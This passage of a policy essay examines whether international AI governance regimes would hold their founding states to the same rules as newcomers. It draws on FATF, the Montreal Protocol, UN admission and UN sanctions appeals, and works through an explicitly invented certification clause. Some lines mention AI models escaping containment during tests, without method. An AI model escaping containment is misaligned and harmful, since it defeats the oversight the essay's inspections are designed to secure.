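Congress eventually passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, which took effect in January 2024 and covered some 32 million companies. FATF raised the American grade to "largely compliant" that March. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed nearly all the companies the law had covered. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, unless the owners were American. A grade based on an old inspection can therefore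 remain in place after the law behind it has been weakened, so an audit needs some way to reopen a result when an incumbent changes its rules.

### Who would inspect the founders of an AI regime

Three proposals for AI borrow from these regimes or from nuclear and chemical arms control. As written, each would apply its rules to the founders.

| Proposal | Who inspects the founders | What happens if a founder fails |
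|---|---|---|
| Certification of states (Trager and colleagues) | National regulators inspect companies, and an international body audits the regulators | Certified states stop buying its AI products and may stop selling it chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | An international AI agency | Other members stop sending it the most advanced chips |
| Draft treaty banning superintelligence | The United States and China inspect each other, alongside a technical body | The governing council can impose penalties, but a council member can block them |

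### Certification backed by trade

Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified state would have to enforce rules such as licensing for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They argue for making trade depend on a certificate, citing research which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

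The founders' companies would answer to their own national regulators, which protects technical secrets but may make inspections less credible. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of an elevator company. He said that if a sign named the building's owner as the inspector, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Auditing the regulator reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the FAA's high audit score before the 737 MAX crashes shows. The international body could also examine a random sample of company files under the home government's supervision.

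A founder that failed the audit should lose its certificate like any other state. If certified states had to put the trade restrictions into their own law, buying from an uncertified founder would put their own certificates at risk. That would prevent governments from quietly exempting an ally. It would also require a small country to give up American AI products as soon as the United States failed the audit, and many would probably prefer to leave the scheme.

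A founder with a reserved seat on the board could help block the withdrawal of its own certificate, unless the rules made it step aside. Trager and colleagues compare their audit with FATF's assessment of 11 outcomes. If the AI audit averaged its results, a founder with excellent laws could pass despite having insecure laboratories. Requiring a minimum score on each essential subject would prevent this.

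Trager and colleagues would also allow individual states to run their own ratings, as the US does through the FAA. Such ratings could expose a lenient international audit. But Trager and colleagues warn that leading states might refuse to trade with other countries unless they can inspect those countries' companies, which would be controversial and could make the international certificate less valuable.

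### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international agency. Unlike the body that Trager and colleagues propose, this agency would monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. A state that stopped complying would lose access to the chips but could regain it by complying again. Stockpiling chips would not help it for long because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

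The penalty is much weaker against the founders, because they make the chips. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the home of the key suppliers. None of them controls the whole supply chain, so in principle the others could punish the United States for failing an inspection. Taiwan could stop making chips for American companies, or the Netherlands could stop selling the machines that print them. In practice these governments depend on the United States for their defence, and it is hard to imagine any of them cutting off supplies over a failed inspection.

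Belfield acknowledges that critics may see an "unfair divide" like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent losing access. He also expects the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He replies that export controls already exist and give China no way to earn access, whereas his agreement would. That would be an improvement if China could meet the conditions by its own efforts and an impartial agency judged the result. An agency made up of American allies would have trouble persuading China that it was impartial.

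The founders' own companies might fail the safeguards at first. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached even the third of five security levels for protecting model weights. The third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. If the agreement required that level, the founders could give everyone the same period to reach it. If they kept supplying their own companies in the meantime while refusing chips to others for the same weakness, the tolerance gap would be 1.

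A chip registry would make founders somewhat easier to check. Belfield suggests that it could start with reports from only six companies, five of them American, and that auditors could later inspect a random sample of chips. Starting this way would reverse the usual order, in which the founders first count what other countries own.

### A ban for every party

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with much more demanding rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban every party from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The treaty's founding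 parties would give up the most, since they have the most advanced developers, and the institute accepts in the draft that the United States would lose its lead.

The draft treaty does give early developers one advantage. They could keep using models they had trained before the treaty, including those above the new limit, and could train them further with up to 10^23 operations. The draft estimates that between 50 and 100 such models existed in mid-2025. It justifies the exemption on the practical ground that nobody can recall open-weight models, but this doesn't apply to models that a company keeps on its own servers. Newcomers could never train equivalent models, so the exemption would have an effect similar to the NPT's cut-off date, although early developers would get no special right to build new models.

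The United States and China would inspect each other thoroughly. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and approve any monitored training run in writing before it began, and either side could refuse. Each country would also use its own satellites and intelligence services, and the treaty's technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. For two rivals that don't trust each other, this is probably better than relying on an international agency.

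Other countries would have less protection. Any party could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but the executive council would first have to approve it by consensus. The council would at first include only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The council's other decisions, including penalties for violations, would also need consensus. A smaller state could still take its own "protective actions," which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. Few states could threaten China or the United States in that way, and trying would be extremely dangerous.

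The draft models its surprise inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's are much harder to block. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. But Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever requested such an inspection. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

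National law can also make an equal treaty unequal. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives states no such right. An AI treaty could require each founding state to pass the law that implements it before the treaty took effect, so that other states could read any exceptions before joining.

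Routine inspections may be more useful than surprise ones because nobody has to make an accusation first. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk AI organisations, much as regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. If every large laboratory had them, no company would come under suspicion for having them.

Surprise inspections would still be necessary for hidden sites, but the draft treaty would need a different way of approving them. Under the chemical weapons rule, if the United States accused China, both would have to step aside, leaving nobody on a two-member council to vote.

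## Graduated duties, closed criteria and the right to reasons

An audit of every party will show that some cannot comply straight away, and the regime must then decide how long to give each one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It gave developing countries later deadlines than rich ones, which had used most of these chemicals. In the mid-1980s Americans consumed more than a kilogram per person a year. The first and heaviest duties therefore fell on the countries that did most to write the treaty, the reverse of the arrangement in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

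### The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay

The terms for developing countries are in UNEP's *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme. A developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person when it joined, or at any later time until 1 January 1999. It then had ten extra years to meet the schedule that the parties had agreed in London in 1990. Its cuts started from a baseline:

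baseline = the lower of average consumption in 1995–97 and 0.3 kg × population

Suppose a developing country of 50 million people used an average of 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in 1995–97. The ceiling was 0.3 kg per person, or 15,000 tonnes, so its baseline was the lower figure of 10,000. It had to stay at or below that level from July 1999, then cut its use to 5,000 tonnes in 2005, 1,500 in 2007 and zero in 2010. Rich countries had to stop by 1996, after bringing their own deadline forward. The formula was flawed because a country that used more CFCs in 1995–97 got a larger allowance, up to the ceiling.

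The original 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 5* contained the ten-year delay, but the treaty had no dedicated fund, and China and India stayed out. In London in 1990 the rich countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. They promised $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the fund's executive committee, and any vote needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of both the developing and the rich countries.

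Article 5 also contains a reciprocal condition, similar to the one the tax havens demanded. The parties acknowledge that developing countries' compliance will depend on the promised money and technology. A country that has taken "all practicable steps" but can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This is narrower than a general right to wait for others, because the country must first try to comply.

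The Montreal Protocol has had good results. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and developing countries ended almost all legal CFC use on schedule in 2010. Projections cited in the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* show the ozone layer returning to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Breaches have occurred. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

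Nobody has measured how much resentment the Montreal Protocol's delay for developing countries caused, but their later behaviour suggests that it was modest. They accepted faster cuts to a second group of chemicals in 2007 and limits on a third in 2016, whereas Brazil resisted stricter nuclear inspections. Developing countries had less to complain about under the protocol because the delay favoured the parties that had done the least damage, had an end date and came with money. The delay also passes the four-part test for a justified difference, since its terms were public, served the treaty's purpose, covered any developing country below the limit and required a review by 1995.

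It also helped that chemical companies had substitutes to sell and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Unlike giving up nuclear weapons, giving up CFCs doesn't reduce a country's military power. The contrast with the nuclear regime therefore can't show how much of the goodwill came from the delay and the fund. China's and India's decisions are better evidence for the fund, because the offer of a delay alone had not persuaded them to join.

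The deadlines were temporary, but South Korea and Singapore still count as developing countries under the treaty, decades after becoming rich. The 2016 agreement dealt with differences among developing countries by setting two schedules. Most must cut the chemicals to 20% of their baseline by 2045. A second group, which includes India and several Gulf states, starts four years later but must reach 15% by 2047.

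The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries that used few CFCs did limited harm because ozone damage builds up gradually. Some AI duties are similar. A small developer that publishes its first audited safety report a year late has probably not endangered anyone. But if containment fails, a single escape during a test can do the damage. An AI regime could copy the ten-year delay for duties that are expensive to meet and cause harm only gradually if missed, but it should not give anyone extra time to secure a test environment.

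### Five conditions for joining the United Nations

A developing country could work out for itself whether it qualified for the Montreal Protocol's delay, but countries applying to join the United Nations in the 1940s could not be sure whether they would be admitted. The Soviet Union and the Western powers blocked each other's candidates, and the Soviet Union would support Italy and Finland only if Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were admitted too. In November 1947 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could make its consent to one country's admission depend on the admission of others.

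In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that the five conditions in Article 4 of the UN Charter are a closed list. An applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the obligations of the Charter, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so. These conditions are both necessary and sufficient, which puts into legal form the "if and only if" rule that even application requires.

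The judges reasoned that a list of conditions for admission would lose its significance if members could add to it, because they would have almost unlimited discretion. Tying one country's admission to another's added a new condition, because it had nothing to do with the applicant's own qualifications. Members had to consider each application separately and on its merits.

The opinion left members wide discretion, because they could weigh any factor that they could "reasonably and in good faith" connect with the five conditions, which the judges called "very wide and very elastic". It also applied only to what members said about their votes. The judges wrote that members' private reasons were "subject to no control". A government could therefore keep trading votes without saying so, or while stating publicly that the other side's candidates were not peace-loving.

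Four of the six dissenters, from Britain, Canada, France and Poland, argued in a joint opinion that the conditions were necessary but not sufficient, so members could also weigh political considerations in good faith. That is a reasonable reading of a Charter that gives the decision to two political bodies, and the judges did not divide along Cold War lines. But under this reading, an applicant that met all five conditions would still have no claim to be admitted.

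Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to "all other peace-loving States", but the founders never had to pass this test. They joined under a separate article, which required only that they take part in the founding and ratify the Charter. The League of Nations had expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939 for invading Finland, yet the Soviet Union, as a founding UN member with a veto, later helped judge whether Finland was peace-loving. A closed list of criteria stops existing members from adding new requirements for applicants, but it doesn't make those members meet the criteria themselves.

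### The package of 1955

The court's opinion was advisory, and the vetoes continued. Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) won nine votes in the Security Council, but the Soviet Union vetoed its admission, according to a 1949 report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

By 1955 most governments wanted a deal on admitting new members. According to the yearbook of the United Nations, the General Assembly voted on 8 December by 52 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to ask the Security Council to consider 18 applicants together. Cuba had proposed wording that recalled the five conditions and the court's opinion, but delegates rejected its amendments by 37 or 38 votes to 7. Australia voted for the package while regretting "the sacrifice of Article 4".

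The deal nearly collapsed in the Security Council. On 13 December the government in Taiwan, which held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia's application. The Soviet Union then vetoed 13 other applicants, and the Council rejected the remaining four, Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew his objections and proposed admitting 16 countries, leaving out Mongolia and Japan. The Council agreed by 8 votes to none, with 3 abstentions. The General Assembly admitted all 16 that evening, including Finland, whose invasion had led the League to expel the Soviet Union exactly 16 years earlier.

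Ten of the Council's eleven members supported Japan's admission, but the Soviet Union vetoed it twice more in two days because Mongolia had been left out. The Council returned to Japan's application on 12 December 1956, according to the UN Security Council's *Seven Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Meeting* (1956). Japan joined that month, but Mongolia was not admitted until 1961.

Delegates followed the form of the court's opinion by voting on each country separately. But New Zealand's representative, presiding over the Council, had said openly that no candidate was likely to succeed without an understanding on all 18. There is a decent argument for the deal, since Ireland, Italy and Austria had done nothing to deserve years of exclusion, and most speakers thought a broad membership was worth more than a strict reading of Article 4. It was still unfair to Japan, which had to wait another year because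 of a dispute over another country.

Closed criteria failed here because the conditions were vague and the parties judging them had vetoes. The same problems remain at the UN. Imseis's *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine* uses the handling of Palestine's 2011 application to question the organisation's commitment to the international rule of law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is even further from the court's standard because its membership factors are not a closed list, so China can link India's application to Pakistan's without breaking a written rule.

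### Appeals against UN sanctions

A closed list of criteria does little for an applicant unless someone independent can check how officials applied it. The UN's sanctions lists show how such a check can develop. The Security Council puts people on these lists to freeze their assets or stop them travelling. Their appeals seek removal rather than admission, but the procedural problem is much the same, because a political body decides, partly on secret evidence, about someone who takes no part in its discussions.

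In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, under its sanctions against al-Qaida and the Taliban. There was then no procedure for requesting removal from the list. Kadi sued in the European Union's courts, which rejected his case in 2005 but ruled for him in 2008. EU officials gave him more information about the grounds and relisted him, and he won again. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, recall the fear that European states would stop carrying out the Council's decisions if their highest court ordered them to, and that other countries would follow.

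The Council responded in stages. From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the listing, but this did not help anyone whose government was unwilling. From 2006 listed people could write to a "focal point" in the UN secretariat, which forwarded requests without assessing them. In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson for the counter-terrorism list, who gathers evidence, interviews the petitioner and recommends an outcome. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all fifteen Council members agree to reject it, which they have never done.

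That voting rule matters more than the ombudsperson's title. The government that proposed a listing could keep it in place alone under ordinary consensus, but under the reversed rule it needs the other fourteen members to agree. The ombudsperson still can't issue binding decisions, though in practice the recommendations have had the same effect.

By September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases after the ombudsperson's full review, granting 71 requests and denying 31 (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). The 70% success rate doesn't show how many of the original listings were mistakes, because the ombudsperson asks whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, not whether the original decision was right. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to apply.

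Court cases better indicate whether the appeal made the system more acceptable. Before the ombudsperson began work in 2010, 18 of the 19 completed lawsuits against UN listings concerned the counter-terrorism list. All 13 completed since 2017 concerned other lists, whose targets can't appeal to the ombudsperson. The numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if a credible appeal made people less likely to sue. Some courts also now decline cases until the person has tried the appeal.

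The reform created a new double standard. In 2025, 536 of the UN's 879 listings (61%) fell outside the ombudsperson's remit. Under changes the Council made in 2024, the focal point for those cases gathers evidence and writes a report, but it may not recommend an outcome. Biersteker and van den Herik find no clear rationale for the difference. None of the procedures includes a periodic review of every name, so a listing can outlast the conflict that prompted it.

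### An illustrative admission clause

No regime has adopted the illustrative clause below, and its numbers are invented. It concerns a certificate that lets a developer release new frontier models in member states and vote on technical standards.

1. Every developer needs a certificate, including those based in founding states. A certificate lasts 24 months and never renews itself. Inspectors may reopen it after a serious incident or a change in the developer's safeguards.
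2. A developer qualifies if it meets the following conditions. Nobody may add others for a particular developer.
   - It scores at least 90 out of 100 on the containment inspection.
   - It scores at least 80 out of 100 on the inspection of how it protects model weights.
   - It has searched its test records for the past 12 months by the published method and reported every escape.
   - An outside auditor has checked its safety records in the past year.
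3. A developer that spent less than $100 million in the previous year has 12 months from certification to complete the audit, and a common fund pays half the cost. This allowance ends after four years unless members vote to renew it.
4. Inspectors decide within 60 days of receiving a complete file. They give written reasons, including each score, the evidence for it and what the developer must change. They may put dangerous details in a confidential annex for the developer's security-cleared representative.
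5. A developer that fails has 90 days to fix the problem and pass a second inspection. After that it must apply again. It may not release new frontier models or vote until it passes.
6. A developer may appeal within 30 days to a panel of three, which decides within 90 days. Panel members may not work for a developer or for a government whose country has a frontier developer.
7. The panel's decision stands unless every member state votes to overturn it.
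8. Members must give 12 months' notice of any change to the conditions, which then applies to every developer on the same day.

Alder and Linden are two invented companies. Alder is an incumbent that helped found the regime and spent $6 billion last year. Linden is an applicant that spent $80 million. Both submit complete files on day 0, and Alder's current certificate expires on day 60.

| Condition | Needed | Alder | Linden |
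|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 90 | 84 | 93 |
| Protection of weights | 80 | 91 | 76 |
| Search of test records | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Outside audit | Within the past year | Complete | Allowed 12 more months |

On day 60 both companies receive written reasons for failing. Neither may release a new frontier model or vote. If the regime had averaged the two scores and set the pass mark at 85, Alder would have passed with 87.5 and Linden would have failed with 84.5, even though Linden contains its models better.

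Linden limits how many employees can copy its weights. Inspectors return on day 140, score Linden 83 and issue the certificate. Its audit is due 12 months later and will cost $400,000, half of which the fund will pay.

Alder appeals on day 80, arguing that the inspectors tested an environment it was about to retire. On day 170 the panel accepts part of the argument and raises Alder's score to 88, which is still a failing score. Alder's home government wants to overturn the decision but can't persuade every other member to join it. Alder rebuilds the environment, applies again on day 180 and gets a new certificate on day 240. It has been unable to release a new model for 180 days, and might have shortened that by 100 days if it had made repairs during the appeal.

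The regime kept no failing incumbent and admitted no failing applicant, so the tolerance gap is 0/1 − 0/1 = 0. If the members had waived the containment condition for Alder but not the security condition for Linden, the gap would have been 1.

The clause can't guarantee that the pass marks are right. Members who expected Alder to score 84 could have set the containment mark at 80 from the start. The notice period only prevents members from lowering the mark late to save Alder's certificate, because a change proposed on day 60 would take effect long after Alder had either repaired its environment or lost the certificate. It would be better for members to set the marks before anyone sees a score. Panel members from countries without frontier developers may lack technical expertise, so they would need their own advisers.

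### Secret evidence and slow appeals

Written reasons can leave out dangerous details, which answers officials who may object that the reasons would help attackers. The same concern favours keeping the American hacking test secret. Alder needs to know that it scored 84 when 90 was required, but officials don't need to publish how a model got out.

The ombudsperson's office has handled secrets that are harder to disclose. By September 2024 it had 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information. Since June 2024, petitioners have received the full report on their case except for security-sensitive passages. But governments don't always cooperate. In the two cases that finished in the six months before Malanjum's report, seven states did not respond to the office.

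An AI panel would have an easier task in one respect. A person on a sanctions list may not know what an intelligence service has recorded, but much of the dangerous information in Alder's file would be about Alder's own models, so its engineers could discuss that evidence without learning anything new. Material about competitors would be harder to handle. Alder couldn't see Linden's file to check whether inspectors had used the same method, so the panel would have to compare the files for Alder.

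Delay is a more serious problem. According to Malanjum, the committee removed Yassine Chekkouri from the list in August 2024, 14 months after his case began. Gathering information took six months, the discussions and report took four, and the committee's decision took another four. An AI developer could have replaced its model in that time. The panel in the illustration could move faster because it would start with a recent inspection file and wouldn't have to request evidence from dozens of governments.

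Deadlines can also be missed because posts are vacant. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that a prolonged delay in choosing chairs for the Council's sanctions committees and other subsidiary bodies has put significant strain on those bodies' work. Outgoing chairs had asked for faster appointments in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Briefings by Chairs of subsidiary bodies of the Security Council* (2025). When Biersteker and van den Herik wrote, the improved focal point had no one in post, largely because the permanent members disagreed. An AI regime could avoid this by keeping a list of approved panel members and drawing three by lot for each case.

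Expiring certificates would also help. In most regimes an incumbent loses nothing when inspectors are slow, because it stays admitted while applicants wait. If Alder's certificate runs out on day 60 whether or not the inspectors have finished, Alder and its government have a strong reason to make sure there are enough inspectors. They might instead press for a temporary extension, which would be fair only if applicants waiting for a late decision received the same temporary permission.

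### When a founder threatens to leave

A leading state whose company failed could withdraw. No clause can prevent that, but the regime could require a year's notice, as China's AI organisation does, and keep the certification rules in force until the year is over. The initial decision and an appeal take at most 180 days, so Alder's government couldn't avoid a ruling by giving notice on the day the inspectors arrived. It could still ignore the ruling, and small members would struggle to do much about it.

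Powerful members can also weaken an appeal process without leaving. The Council has to keep renewing the ombudsperson's mandate, which now runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. Malanjum complained that the office still lacked full autonomy from the UN secretariat. An AI appeal panel would be safer with a permanent mandate and a budget fixed several years ahead.

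The risk that members will leave doesn't always lead to leniency. In the Kadi case, the danger that European states would stop cooperating pushed the UN Security Council towards a fairer procedure. Smaller members of an AI regime could apply similar pressure by threatening not to recognise certificates if inspectors excused Alder. The threat would work only if those members bought enough of Alder's products.

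If the members had to offer Alder's government a concession to keep it in the regime, they could let Alder vote during its repairs while keeping the ban on new releases. Linden could fairly call that a double standard, since it had no vote during its own repairs. But the concession would affect only Alder's standing, and the models from the failing test environment would stay off the market.
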